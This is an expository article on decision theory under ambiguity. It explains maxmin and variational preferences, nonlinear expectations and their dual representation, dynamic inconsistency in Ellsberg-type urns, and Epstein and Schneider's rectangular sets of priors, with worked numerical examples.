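# Time-consistent nonlinear expectations under model ambiguity

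## Valuing options when the probabilities are not known

A nonlinear expectation is a rule that turns an uncertain payoff into a single number, like an ordinary average, but the value of two gambles held together need not equal the sum of their separate values. Economists, statisticians and mathematicians in finance use such rules for a decision-maker who has several candidate probability models and no good reason to fully trust any one of them. The usual method is to compute the average payoff under each model and use the worst result, perhaps with some allowance for how implausible the worst model is.

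This works well for a one-time choice. But when information arrives in stages and the decision-maker repeats the valuation at each stage, later valuations may disagree with earlier ones. Valuations are time-consistent if, whenever two plans agree until tomorrow and the first is at least as good as the second in every situation that may arise then, the first is also at least as good today.

### Risk and ambiguity

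In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished "risk", where numerical probabilities apply, from "uncertainty", where they do not. For decades it was unclear what the distinction meant in practice, because people bet on events for which they have no statistics, and the odds they accept look very much like probabilities. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage made this idea exact with a list of postulates about choices between gambles. Anyone who obeys the postulates chooses as if they had assigned a probability to every event and then maximised expected utility. If everyone always obeyed them, there would be no cases of uncertainty in Knight's sense.

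Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) describes a choice in which many people break Savage's postulates. Urn I holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. Urn II holds exactly 50 of each. A bet on a colour pays 100 dollars if a ball of that colour is drawn from the chosen urn, and nothing otherwise. Most people are indifferent between red and black within either urn. But most would rather bet on red from Urn II than on red from Urn I, and likewise for black. The preference for red implies that they give red from Urn I a probability below 1/2, while the preference for black implies a probability above 1/2, so no single probability fits both.

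1. The choice on red requires $1/2 > p$.
2. The choice on black requires $1/2 > 1-p$.
3. Adding the two gives $1 > 1$.

So no value of $p$ fits. Since all the bets have the same two prizes, changing the utility for money does not remove the contradiction. A small minority prefers Urn I for both colours, which reverses the inequalities and leads to the same contradiction. Ellsberg's own evidence was informal, but he pointed to a nearly identical experiment by the economist John Chipman that supported it.

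Urn II involves only risk because its probabilities are known. With Urn I, the person faces ambiguity because they do not know which probability model is right. Ambiguity aversion is a preference for the urn with known probabilities, other things equal.

The postulate most at stake is Savage's sure-thing principle, which says that if two gambles pay the same amount when some event occurs, the size of that payment should not affect the choice between them. As Ellsberg set out the argument for it, if you would not prefer the second gamble after learning that the event had occurred, nor after learning that it had not, you should not prefer it before you learn anything. This is very close to time consistency, so a theory that relaxes the principle to allow for ambiguity aversion is likely to run into difficulties once information starts to arrive. Ellsberg's three-colour urn is the standard example.

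### The worst case over a set of priors

What rule might the majority be following? Looking only at the worst outcome will not do, because the worst outcome is zero dollars for either urn. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, moved the worst case up a level, from outcomes to averages. Their decision-maker has too little information to settle on one prior, meaning one probability model for everything that may happen, and so keeps a set $C$ of them. The value of an option $f$ is its lowest expected utility over the set:

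$$V(f)=\min_{P\in C}E_P[u(f)].$$

The maxmin rule picks the option with the highest such value. Suppose the set for Urn I contains every probability of red between 0.4 and 0.6, and utility equals money. Then a bet on either colour is worth 40 from Urn I and 50 from Urn II. Maxmin avoids the three-line contradiction because it values the two Urn I bets with different priors, 0.4 on red for the red bet and 0.6 on red for the black bet.

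Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the formula from conditions on preferences, the most distinctive of which are certainty independence and uncertainty aversion. Under certainty independence, mixing two options in the same proportion with the same sure thing never reverses their ranking. The classical independence axiom requires this for mixtures with any option, which rules out a preference for hedging. Under uncertainty aversion, if someone is indifferent between two options, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. For example, suppose a fair coin decides whether you bet on red or on black from Urn I. You win with probability one half whatever the urn contains, so this hedge is worth 50, although each bet alone is worth 40. Together with the ordinary requirements of ordering, continuity and monotonicity, these two conditions hold exactly when the maxmin formula represents the person's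 choices for some utility function and some closed, convex set of priors. The set is unique unless the person is indifferent among all options.

That result is strong, but it leaves open where the set comes from. A wide set may reflect thin evidence or a nervous temperament, and choices alone do not show which. Gilboa and Schmeidler allowed that the chooser could be either a Bayesian with several priors instead of one, or a statistician facing a list of possible distributions. In the second case, the axioms support Abraham Wald's minimax criterion, which can imply extreme caution. If the set for Urn I contains every possible composition, including no red balls and no black balls, a bet on either colour is worth nothing, and the maxmin chooser would trade it for one cent. Few people are that cautious. Ellsberg thought that many act conservatively "without actually expecting the worst", treating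 bad outcomes as somewhat more likely than their best estimates suggest.

### Penalising implausible models

A set of priors has a hard edge, since a model either counts fully or does not count at all. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, gave an axiomatic basis to a graded version. Each model $P$ carries a penalty $\alpha(P)$, a number from zero to infinity that is larger the less plausible the model is, and the value of an option becomes

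$$V(f)=\min_{P}\{E_P[u(f)]+\alpha(P)\}.$$

In *Dynamic Variational Preferences* (2005), Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini explained the plus sign as part of a game against a malevolent Nature, who picks the model that minimizes the decision-maker's expected utility plus a penalty for that model. A model with a large penalty rarely produces the minimum because the penalty raises the total.

For example, you may be unsure whether a coin is fair. You consider five probabilities of heads. One half seems entirely plausible to you, and the others seem less plausible the further they are from it. The table shows the mean payoff plus the penalty for a bet that pays the stake on heads and nothing on tails.

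| Probability of heads | Penalty | Stake 10 | Stake 100 | Stake 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40 | 42 | 60 | 240 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 8 | 44 | 404 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 10 | 64 | 604 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 48 | 120 | 840 |
| **Value (column minimum)** | | **5** | **44** | **240** |

The decision-maker treats the coin as fair at a stake of 10, as mildly biased at 100, and at 1,000 uses the far-fetched model in which heads has probability 0.2. A plain set of priors could not produce this pattern, because if all five models counted fully, the bet would be worth a fifth of the stake at every size. Whether caution should grow with the stake depends on the application. Föllmer and Schied (2002), in *Convex measures of risk and trading constraints*, had a good reason for wanting this in finance, where a very large position may be hard to sell, so that risk grows faster than the position's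 size.

The valuation in this example is nonlinear, meaning that the value of two bets together can differ from the sum of their separate values. By symmetry, a bet of 100 on tails is also worth 44, so the two bets valued separately total 88. Someone who holds both receives 100 for certain, so the pair is worth 100.

One penalty deserves an early introduction because so much of the later theory uses it. Start from a reference model $P$ and charge each alternative $Q$ in proportion to its relative entropy, the average under $Q$ of the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between $Q$ and $P$. As Föllmer, Schied and Weber (2007), in *Robust preferences and robust portfolio choice*, note, the minimum then has a closed form. With a weight $w$ on relative entropy it is

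$$-w\log E_P\!\left[e^{-X/w}\right].$$

For a fair reference coin, a stake of 100 and a weight of 100, the value is about 38. Under the worst model, the probability of heads is about 0.27, and the value is the sum of a mean of 26.9 and a penalty of 11.1. A larger weight increases the penalty for departing from the reference model and moves the value toward 50. Other penalties are based on data, such as one that is larger for models that fit past observations poorly.

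### Nonlinear expectations and their representation

So far the worst case has been an assumption. It turns out to follow from a few modest requirements on the valuation itself. Let payoffs be in units of utility, so that any dislike of plain risk is already inside them, and write $\underline{\mathcal E}(X)$ for the value of a payoff $X$. Three requirements define a nonlinear expectation:

- it is monotone: if $X$ pays at least as much as $Y$ in every state, then $\underline{\mathcal E}(X)\ge\underline{\mathcal E}(Y)$;
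- it keeps constants: $\underline{\mathcal E}(c)=c$;
- it shifts with constants: $\underline{\mathcal E}(X+c)=\underline{\mathcal E}(X)+c$.

Cohen (2016), in *Data-driven nonlinear expectations for statistical uncertainty in decisions*, also asks that monotonicity be strict, so that two payoffs, one never below the other, have equal values only if they coincide with probability one. A cautious valuation of payoffs is in addition concave:

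$$\underline{\mathcal E}(\lambda X+(1-\lambda)Y)\ \ge\ \lambda\,\underline{\mathcal E}(X)+(1-\lambda)\,\underline{\mathcal E}(Y)\quad\text{for }0\le\lambda\le1.$$

The hedging idea also applies to risk measures, which should not rise when a portfolio is diversified. Föllmer and Schied point out that a popular measure, value at risk, can do so. It is the smallest amount of cash that keeps the probability of a loss below a chosen level.

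Sign conventions differ across this literature, which causes confusion. Many works, including Cohen's, value losses instead of payoffs. A cautious person then looks for the highest expected loss after subtracting the penalty, and the valuation is convex. The lower expectation of a payoff is $\underline{\mathcal E}(X)=\min_Q\{E_Q[X]+\alpha(Q)\}$ and the upper expectation of a loss is $\overline{\mathcal E}(L)=\max_Q\{E_Q[L]-\alpha(Q)\}$. The two conventions are equivalent because $\underline{\mathcal E}(X)=-\overline{\mathcal E}(-X)$. Cohen uses the pair as an interval prediction, which runs from 44 to 56 for the bet that pays 100 on heads. Finance usually uses the convex risk measure $\rho(X)=-\underline{\mathcal E}(X)$, which is the capital needed to make a position acceptable. Someone who pays 60 for that bet holds a position worth $-16$ and needs 16 in capital.

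Föllmer and Schied proved the theorem that ties the requirements to the worst case, and Frittelli and Rosazza Gianin (2002), in *Putting order in risk measures*, reached such a representation by duality in the same year. In payoff terms, with finitely many states, every concave nonlinear expectation has the form

$$\underline{\mathcal E}(X)=\min_Q\{E_Q[X]+\alpha(Q)\}$$

for some penalty $\alpha$ whose smallest value is zero, and every such formula satisfies the requirements above (apart from Cohen's strictness).

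The easy direction is that a mean plus a fixed number is monotone and shifts with constants, and a minimum of such expressions keeps both properties and is concave. Because the smallest penalty is zero, a constant payoff is valued at itself. For the other direction, call a payoff acceptable if its value is at least zero. Concavity makes the collection of acceptable payoffs convex. Subtracting slightly more than its value from any payoff $Y$ gives a point just outside this collection. By a standard result of convex geometry, a flat surface separates that point from the collection, and the surface corresponds to a list of weights, one for each state. Monotonicity rules out negative weights, because an acceptable payoff stays acceptable when it pays more. Rescaled to sum to one, the weights form a probability model under which the mean of $Y$ plus the penalty is barely above $\underline{\mathcal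 E}(Y)$. The existence of the models therefore follows from monotonicity, concavity and the conditions on constants. With infinitely many states, the argument also needs a continuity condition, and the minimum may become an infimum that no single model attains.

The smallest penalty that works has an explicit formula,

$$\alpha(Q)=\sup_X\{\underline{\mathcal E}(X)-E_Q[X]\},$$

the largest amount by which the valuation ever exceeds the mean under $Q$. Larger penalties can give the same valuation. In the coin example the model with heads at 0.45 was missing, which amounts to an infinite penalty, yet adding it with a penalty of 2 would change no value.

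Maxmin is the special case of the formula in which caution does not depend on scale, so multiplying a payoff by any positive number multiplies its value by the same number. If the valuation then exceeds the mean under $Q$ for even one payoff, scaling that payoff up makes the excess arbitrarily large, so $\alpha(Q)$ is infinite. Otherwise $\alpha(Q)$ is zero. Models with an infinite penalty never attain the minimum, so the formula reduces to the lowest mean over the models with zero penalty. *Dual Representation of Robust Risk Measures and Uncertainty Sets* (2026) extends the representation to risk measures that already contain a worst case over an uncertainty set.

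### Information that arrives in stages

Nothing so far involves time. We can add it by tossing a coin three times, which gives eight possible sequences. Maccheroni and colleagues draw them as a tree that branches at each toss. Before the first toss, all eight sequences are possible. After the first toss you know which group of four contains the actual sequence, after the second you know which pair, and after the third you know the sequence itself. This fixed schedule of ever finer groupings is called a filtration, and $\mathcal F_t$ denotes the information available at time $t$.

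The conditional expectation at a point in the tree is the average payoff over the sequences that are still possible, with their probabilities rescaled to sum to one. Suppose a bet pays 100 if at least two of three fair coin tosses are heads. After a first head, the bet is worth 75, because it loses only if the next two tosses are both tails. After a first tail, it is worth 25. The average of these two values is 50, which is also the bet's value before the first toss, since four of the eight sequences win.

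The agreement is an instance of the law of iterated expectations. For a single model $P$ and times $s\le t$,

$$E_P[X\mid\mathcal F_s]=E_P\big[\,E_P[X\mid\mathcal F_t]\;\big|\;\mathcal F_s\big].$$

The law of iterated expectations holds because the probability of a whole sequence is the probability of its first step times the conditional probability of the rest. Averaging in two rounds multiplies the same factors in a different order. The law holds even when the tosses are not independent and the first changes the odds of the second. Suppose a coin is equally likely to have a heads probability of 0.8 or 0.2, and a bet pays 100 if the second toss is heads. A first head raises the weight on the 0.8 coin to 0.8, which makes the bet worth 68. After a first tail it is worth 32. The average is 50, the same as the bet's value before the first toss.

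Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, trace the time consistency of expected utility to the law of iterated expectations. If one plan has the higher conditional value after both heads and tails, averaging with the same first-step probabilities cannot reverse the order. The law also lets a planner start at the end of the tree and work backward one step at a time without contradicting the valuation made at the start.

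A worst-case valuation replaces each of these averages with a minimum over models. Calculating today's value directly takes one minimum over models of the whole tree, while the backward calculation takes a separate minimum at every branching point. The model that is worst after heads may not be the one that is worst after tails, so the two calculations may give different values.

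## How a worst-case planner comes to contradict itself

Epstein and Schneider adapted Ellsberg's three-colour urn to show how the two calculations can disagree. The urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or green in an unknown ratio. Someone draws one ball. Bet $f$ pays 1 if the ball is red or green, and bet $g$ pays 1 if it is blue or green. The decision-maker knows from the start that, before learning its colour, they will be told whether the ball is green.

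The decision-maker gives red a probability of exactly 1/3 and thinks the probability of blue could be anywhere from 1/6 to 1/2, or between 15 and 45 balls. Green has the remaining probability. The table gives the chance of winning each bet at both ends of this range and in the middle. The last two columns use prior-by-prior updating, which applies Bayes' rule separately to every prior in the set.

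| Blue balls | Green balls | $f$ at the start | $g$ at the start | $f$ after "not green" | $g$ after "not green" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 45 | 5/6 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 30 | 30 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 45 | 15 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| **Lowest value** | | **1/2** | **2/3** | **0.4** | **1/3** |

At the start, $g$ is worth 2/3 and $f$ only 1/2. Exactly 60 balls are blue or green, whatever the split between the two colors, so $g$ has known odds, while $f$ is less likely to pay if few balls are green. After the message "not green", $f$ becomes a bet on red and $g$ a bet on blue. Both are now ambiguous, and $f$ has the better worst case, 0.4 against 1/3. After the message "green", both bets are certain to pay 1.

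This violates time consistency, because $f$ is worse than $g$ at the start even though it is better after one message and ties after the other. A maxmin decision-maker would plan to hold $g$ and then, on hearing "not green", want to exchange it for $f$. No single prior in the set leads to this reversal. For example, $f$ is better both before and after the message if there are 15 blue balls, and $g$ is better both times if there are 45.

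### Worst cases from different priors

The backward calculation shows where the disagreement comes from. After "not green", the worst case for $g$ is 15 blue balls, which makes it worth 1/3. One step earlier, the worst case is that "not green" is as likely as possible, since $g$ is certain to win if the ball is green. That probability reaches 5/6 when only 15 balls are green. The backward value of $g$ is therefore

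$$\tfrac56\cdot\tfrac13+\tfrac16\cdot1=\tfrac49.$$

But the urn cannot hold 15 blue and 15 green balls, because the two colours add up to 60. The direct calculation has to use one composition throughout, so fewer blue balls always mean more green ones, and $g$ stays at 2/3. For $f$, the same composition, 45 blue and 15 green, is worst at both points, so both calculations give 1/2. So a planner who works backward prefers $f$ to $g$ from the start.

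*Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency* (Epstein and Ji, 2019) gives this kind of mismatch as the general cause of the inconsistency. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (Lim, 2026) describes the mismatch as a change in the rules of the game against Nature. Nature must commit to one prior if the decision-maker evaluates a whole plan at the start, but can choose a different prior each time if the decision-maker evaluates the plan afresh after each observation.

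Lim's example concerns a policy tested in one population and considered for another. The effect in the study population is either −2 or 2, with equal probability, and the effect in the target population is within 1 of that value. The decision-maker is also sure that the target effect is zero on average, so approving the policy regardless of the study's result has an expected payoff of zero under every prior.

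Now suppose the study gets the sign right three times in four. After an unfavourable result, the worst prior puts the target effect at −3 or 3, and the expected payoff from approval is −1.5. After a favourable result, the worst prior puts the effect at −1 or 1, and the expected payoff is 0.5. The two results are equally likely, so the average is −0.5, although every prior in the original set gives an average of zero. The gap widens as the study becomes more accurate. Statisticians use both methods, and Lim finds little consensus on when to prefer each.

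### Why agreement across time matters

A reversal would do little harm if people could bind themselves to their first plan, but often they cannot. In *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, Lim and Park (2026) describe a drug regulator that publishes an approval rule and then rejects a drug whose trial data satisfy it, and a researcher who commits in advance to a flexible estimator, finds the estimate too noisy, and switches to a more restrictive estimator. Many rules that econometricians recommend are optimal only when judged before the data arrive. Lim and Park call a rule credible if its user has no reason to depart from it after seeing the data.

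The urn can show how much a decision-maker can lose by relying on a plan that is not credible. *Dynamic choice under ambiguity* (Siniscalchi, 2011) adds a safe option, which the decision-maker must take or refuse before the message. It pays 1/2 if the ball is not green and 1 if it is. With Epstein and Schneider's priors, the safe option is worth 7/12 at the start, between $f$ at 1/2 and $g$ at 2/3. A decision-maker who intends to hold $g$ therefore refuses it. If the message is then "not green", they switch to $f$. They could have foreseen this switch, which leaves them with the plan they valued least at the start.

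Backward induction, which settles the last choice first and then works backward, has the same problem. In the urn example, it rejects $g$ at the last step, even though the best plan at the start is to refuse the safe option and then hold $g$. Epstein and Schneider point out that without time consistency, preferences alone do not determine what a person will do. The theorist must also assume how the person resolves conflicts between earlier and later preferences.

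Time consistency also helps to choose an updating rule. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2008) describes it as the main justification for Bayes' rule under expected utility. If a decision-maker updates by picking a new probability measure after each event, only the Bayesian measure keeps their choices consistent with earlier plans. No rule for updating sets of priors has comparable standing, and Epstein and Schneider assumed time consistency partly to find out whether it would single one out. It singled out prior-by-prior updating, provided that the set of priors has a special form.

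Maximum-likelihood updating, an alternative rule, keeps only the priors that gave the observed event its highest probability. It removes the reversal between $f$ and $g$ but creates one between a bet on red alone and a bet on blue alone. After "not green", only the prior with 45 blue balls survives, so $g$ is worth 0.6 and $f$ 0.4. For the other pair, red is worth 1/3 and blue 1/6 at the start, but after "not green" red is worth 0.4 and blue 0.6. After "green", the bets on red and blue are both worth nothing.

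Some statisticians doubt that time consistency is a reasonable demand. They argue that surprises are inevitable, so a good method should allow for them instead of assuming that the decision-maker has foreseen everything. Epstein and Ji accept that a sophisticated person expects to be surprised. They reply that such a person cannot describe what the surprise will be, and that nobody has a convincing model of how this vague awareness should change what the person does today. On this view, time consistency is a sensible guide for the contingencies people can foresee, and they can and should replan when something unforeseen happens.

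This reply relies on there being no better theory, so finding one could weaken it. Still, surprises don't excuse the reversal in the urn example, because the decision-maker knows both possible messages in advance.

### Why no updating rule escapes

Maximum-likelihood updating was bound to fail because the conflict follows from combining time consistency with consequentialism, whatever the details of the updating rule. Consequentialism means judging what to do now only by what can still happen. Dominiak, Dürsch and Lefort (2009), in *A Dynamic Ellsberg Urn Experiment*, define it precisely as treating two bets as equally good, once an event has occurred, if they pay the same in every state within that event.

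Each principle sounds harmless. Savage illustrated the sure-thing principle with a businessman deciding whether to buy a property before a presidential election (quoted in Baccelli and Hartmann, 2023, *The Sure-Thing Principle*). The businessman would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would win, so he concludes that he should buy now. Savage left the principle informal and used it to motivate exact postulates. The second, usually called P2, is the one that matters here.

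To state P2, take an event $E$ that has some chance of occurring. Write $f_Eh$ for the option that pays what $f$ pays if $E$ occurs and what $h$ pays if it does not. The symbol $\succsim$ means "is at least as good as, judged today". P2 requires that for all options $f$, $g$, $h$ and $h'$,

$$f_Eh\succsim g_Eh\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad f_Eh'\succsim g_Eh'.$$

In other words, the common payment outside $E$ is irrelevant. If the decision-maker will learn tomorrow whether $E$ has occurred, P2 for this event follows in four steps.

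1. If $E$ has not occurred, $f_Eh$ and $g_Eh$ pay the same in every state that remains, so consequentialism makes them equally good.
2. If $E$ has occurred, $h$ can no longer affect the outcome. Consequentialism then makes the ranking of $f_Eh$ and $g_Eh$ the same whatever $h$ is.
3. Since the two options tie when $E$ fails, time consistency gives them the same ranking today as they will have if $E$ occurs.
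4. That ranking does not depend on $h$, so today's ranking does not depend on it either.

The third step uses the strong form of time consistency, under which an option is strictly better today if it is strictly better in a situation that may arise and no worse in any other.

In the urn, let $E$ be "not green". The choice is between red and blue if green pays nothing, and between $f$ and $g$ if green pays 1. By P2, anyone who prefers red to blue must also prefer $f$ to $g$. Ellsberg's typical chooser prefers red to blue but $g$ to $f$, so no updating rule can give this person both time consistency and consequentialism.

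If the two principles hold for every event, P2 follows in full. Siniscalchi calls this a folk theorem and traces it to Savage's 1954 book. In *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, Ghirardato (2002) proved it explicitly for a setting where all probabilities are subjective, and derived both expected utility and Bayesian updating from weak axioms that include the two principles.

Giving up expected utility is not always enough to reconcile Ellsberg's choices with time consistency. Epstein and Le Breton (1993), in *Dynamically Consistent Beliefs must be Bayesian*, dropped P2 but kept the rest of Savage's framework. As Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020) summarise the result in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, time consistency then implies that the person's beliefs take the form of a single probability measure, even if the person does not maximise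 expected utility. Ellsberg's choices are incompatible with any such measure.

Consistency need not be required for every possible event, however. Siniscalchi states the equivalence for the events of one fixed filtration, in which case P2 restricts only choices that involve those events. Suppose the message in the urn reveals whether the ball is red instead of whether it is green. If it is red, $f$ pays 1 and $g$ pays nothing. If it is not, $g$ is certain to pay and $f$ has a worst-case value of 1/4. Working backward gives $f$ a value of $\tfrac13\cdot1+\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac14=\tfrac12$ and $g$ a value of 2/3, the same as at the start. The set of priors is the same for both messages, so whether it leads to a contradiction depends on what the decision-maker is going to learn.

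Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, uses this dependence to challenge the whole argument. His example is an investor in a company running drug trials. She knows that the probability of regular performance is 1/3 but doesn't know the separate probabilities of good and bad performance, so her position matches the three-colour urn. The standard argument assumes that she plans for exactly two messages, "bad" and "not bad". But she may think that the company could also say nothing. She could then prefer one bet after "not bad" and the other after silence, and whichever she prefers today would agree with one of her later preferences. Hill argues that time consistency should apply to the contingencies a person has in mind rather than those in a theorist's decision tree.

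That complaint is fair for examples that leave the timing of information vague, but less persuasive for Epstein and Schneider's urn, where the schedule is part of the problem. For such cases, Hill argues that anyone who really planned on the stated tree would hold beliefs that do not produce Ellsberg's choices, so a person who makes those choices must have a different tree in mind. This would make it very hard to show that anyone is inconsistent, even someone who fully understands the schedule.

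### What can give way

Theorists disagree about what to give up. Epstein and Schneider keep both principles but require them to hold for only one filtration. They enlarge the set of priors until the backward and direct calculations agree, which for this urn means choosing $f$ over $g$ from the start. They concede that this rules out an intuitive choice, but think such cases are rare in finance and macroeconomics, where modellers usually describe beliefs one step at a time.

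Hanany and Klibanoff give up consequentialism by letting updating depend on the original plan and the options that were available. They argue that a person choosing an updating rule in advance would want one of this kind, because no other kind serves the person's initial preferences better.

Siniscalchi gives up time consistency and has the decision-maker choose the best of the plans they will actually follow. Epstein and Ji object that it is unclear why anyone would recommend a criterion that produces inconsistent plans and then advise people to act strategically against their future selves.

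In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) argue instead that if treating Ellsberg's choices as rational leads people to care about sunk costs or avoid information, that is a reason to stop treating the choices as rational.

| What gives way | Behaviour in the urn | Main cost | Proponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The demand that both principles hold for every event; one filtration is fixed | Values $f$ at 1/2 and $g$ at 4/9, and chooses $f$ before and after the message | Loses the preference for the known odds of $g$; a new filtration may need a new set of priors | Epstein and Schneider |
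| Consequentialism | Chooses $g$ and keeps it after "not green", but after the same message keeps red over blue if green would have paid nothing | Payments that can no longer occur still affect choices | Hanany and Klibanoff |
| Time consistency | Prefers $g$ at the start, foresees the switch to $f$, and takes the safe option if there is one | The best initial plan is out of reach, and the decision-maker may pay to avoid information | Siniscalchi |
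| Ambiguity aversion | Uses one prior; with 30 blue balls, $f$ and $g$ tie before and after the message | Treats Ellsberg's typical choices as mistakes | Al-Najjar and Weinstein |

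## Enlarging the set of models until it is rectangular

In the three-colour urn, the two calculations give different results for $g$ because the backward one combines parts of different priors. Epstein and Schneider removed this difference by adding such combinations to the set of priors. They also showed that a maxmin decision-maker who accepts consequentialism can be time-consistent on a fixed filtration only if the set already contains all of these combinations.

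### The axioms and the theorem

Epstein and Schneider's decision-maker ranks plans for consumption in every period, and has a separate ranking at each point in the tree. They impose five axioms on these rankings:

- Conditional preference: each ranking obeys consequentialism and depends only on the information available at that point.
- Multiple priors: each ranking satisfies Gilboa and Schmeidler's conditions for maxmin.
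- Risk preference: time and events do not change how the decision-maker ranks lotteries with known odds.
- Dynamic consistency: the rankings are time-consistent, in the strong form that also covers strict preferences.
- Full support: the decision-maker considers every event in the tree possible. Epstein and Schneider add this only for simplicity.

The second axiom is slightly stronger than the original because it applies certainty independence to mixtures with any schedule of lotteries, even one that changes over time. This assumes that hedging between periods has no value.

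To define rectangularity, take a tree with a single message, which reveals which of the events $E_1,\dots,E_n$ has occurred, followed by the final outcome. Any prior $P$ splits into a one-step model, which gives the probabilities $P(E_i)$ of the messages, and a conditional model $P(\cdot\mid E_i)$ for what follows each message. Pasting means assembling a new prior from parts of different ones. If $P_0$ supplies the probabilities of the messages and $P_i$ supplies the conditional model after $E_i$, the result is

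$$Q(A)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}P_0(E_i)\,P_i(A\mid E_i).$$

A set $C$ is rectangular if it contains every $Q$ that its own members can produce in this way. In a longer tree, the same must hold at every point. Write $C_t(\omega)$ for the priors in $C$ after updating on the information at time $t$, when the true state is $\omega$, and $C_t^{+1}(\omega)$ for their one-step models. Epstein and Schneider's definition is then

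$$C_t(\omega)=\Big\{\int p_{t+1}(\omega')\,dm(\omega')\;:\;m\in C_t^{+1}(\omega),\;\;p_{t+1}(\omega')\in C_{t+1}(\omega')\text{ for all }\omega'\Big\}.$$

The integral averages the conditional models $p_{t+1}$, weighted by the one-step model $m$. For any set, the right-hand side contains the left, because pasting a prior's own parts together gives back that prior. Rectangularity adds the reverse inclusion, so pasting together parts of different priors also gives a member of the set.

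The theorem says that the five axioms hold exactly when some closed, convex, rectangular set $C$ of full-support priors, together with a discount factor $\beta$ and a utility function $u$, represents the rankings at every point by

$$V_t(c)=\min_{Q\in C}E_Q\Big[\sum_{s\ge t}\beta^{\,s-t}u(c_s)\;\Big|\;\mathcal F_t\Big].$$

The set of priors and the discount factor are unique. In the simplest case, where all consumption comes at the end, conditional maxmin preferences are time-consistent if and only if the set of priors is rectangular and the decision-maker updates it prior by prior. This parallels the result that links expected utility to Bayes' rule.

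Rakesh Sarin and Peter Wakker had already observed in 1998, in a special setting, that a rectangular set implies time consistency. Katsutoshi Wakai independently reached a characterisation similar to Epstein and Schneider's while studying when people with multiple priors have no reason to trade with each other.

### Why the minimum splits into nested minimums

The tree with one message is enough to see why the theorem holds. Let $X$ be a payoff at the end and let $v_i=\min_{P\in C}E_P[X\mid E_i]$ be its worst-case value after message $E_i$. The claim is that if $C$ is rectangular,

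$$\min_{Q\in C}E_Q[X]=\min_{P\in C}\sum_i P(E_i)\,v_i .$$

1. For every $Q$ in $C$, the law of iterated expectations gives $E_Q[X]=\sum_i Q(E_i)E_Q[X\mid E_i]$, which is at least $\sum_i Q(E_i)v_i$. So the left side is never below the right, whatever the set.
2. Let $P_0$ attain the outer minimum on the right, and let $P_i$ attain the minimum that defines $v_i$. Paste them into a single prior $Q^*$. Its mean is $\sum_i P_0(E_i)v_i$, which is the right side.
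3. If $C$ is rectangular, $Q^*$ belongs to it, so the left side cannot be above the right.

Time consistency follows. If one plan has a higher worst-case value than another after every message, the average of those values is higher under each one-step model, so its lowest average is higher too.

For the converse, suppose that the decision-maker is time-consistent and uses a closed, convex set $C_i$, not necessarily obtained by Bayes' rule, after message $E_i$. If we replace what $X$ pays after each message with a guaranteed payment equal to $X$'s value after that message, the new plan ties with $X$ after every message, so it must tie with $X$ today. The new plan's payoff depends only on the message, so its value today is the lowest average of the guaranteed payments over the one-step models in $C$. This is also the lowest mean of $X$ over all priors that combine a one-step model from $C$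 with a member of each $C_i$.

This holds for every payoff, and two different closed, convex sets cannot have the same lowest mean for every payoff. So $C$ must be the set of all these combinations. Conditioning its members on $E_i$ gives exactly $C_i$, so the decision-maker has updated prior by prior, and $C$ contains all its own pastings. *Dynamically Consistent Preferences Under Imprecise Probabilistic Information* (Riedel, Tallon and Vergopoulos, 2017) uses the same substitution in its proof.

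Engineers call the nested formula a Bellman equation, a recursion that lets a planner solve a long problem one step at a time. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) characterises rectangular sets as those for which such an equation exists for any rewards, starting distribution and discount factor, although the resulting policies can be too cautious.

Freddy Delbaen in 2002 and Frank Riedel in 2004 found the same condition for risk measures that set capital by the highest expected loss over a set of models. The condition's usual names in finance are stability under pasting and m-stability, where the m stands for "multiplicative". If $Z_t$ and $Z'_t$ are the likelihood ratios of two models against a common reference up to time $t$, pasting the second onto the first at time $t$ gives a model whose likelihood ratio at the final time $T$ is $Z_t\cdot Z'_T/Z'_t$. One example is the set of models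 under which the discounted price of a traded asset is a fair game. This set is stable because the fair-game condition applies to each step separately. The no-gain condition plays the same role for graded penalties as rectangularity does for sets.

### Building the set one step at a time

The theorem does not limit what the decision-maker may believe about the next step. Epstein and Schneider point out that a modeller can choose any set of one-step models at each point in the tree, then paste them together backward from the end. The result is the largest set with those one-step models and the only rectangular one.

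The benchmark example is an ambiguous random walk. A quantity starts at zero and moves up or down by one each period. At every point, the decision-maker thinks the probability of a rise is between $(1-\kappa)/2$ and $(1+\kappa)/2$, where $\kappa$ is a number from 0 to 1 that measures the ambiguity. If $\kappa$ is zero, this is an ordinary random walk.

Let $\kappa$ be 0.2, so that the interval runs from 0.4 to 0.6, and let the walk last two periods. A prior then consists of three probabilities of a rise, one at the start, one after a rise and one after a fall. Each can be anywhere in the interval regardless of the other two, so the set of priors is a cube. For a walk of ten periods, a prior consists of 1,023 separate probabilities.

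Tossing a coin with a fixed but unknown bias gives a much smaller set, because the three probabilities must be equal. Suppose a bet pays 100 if the walk is back at zero after two periods. With the fixed coin, the lowest chance of winning is $2\times0.4\times0.6=0.48$, so the bet is worth 48. In the ambiguous random walk, the probability of a fall after a rise and the probability of a rise after a fall can both be 0.4, so the bet is worth only 40.

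Yan (2026) explains in *The Price of Relearning* that an unknown but fixed parameter links the periods, so the set of models it generates is usually not rectangular, and that choosing the one-step models separately replaces this set with its rectangular hull. The ambiguous random walk therefore suits someone who thinks the odds may shift from step to step in ways they cannot describe, but it exaggerates the ambiguity for someone who is sure the coin never changes.

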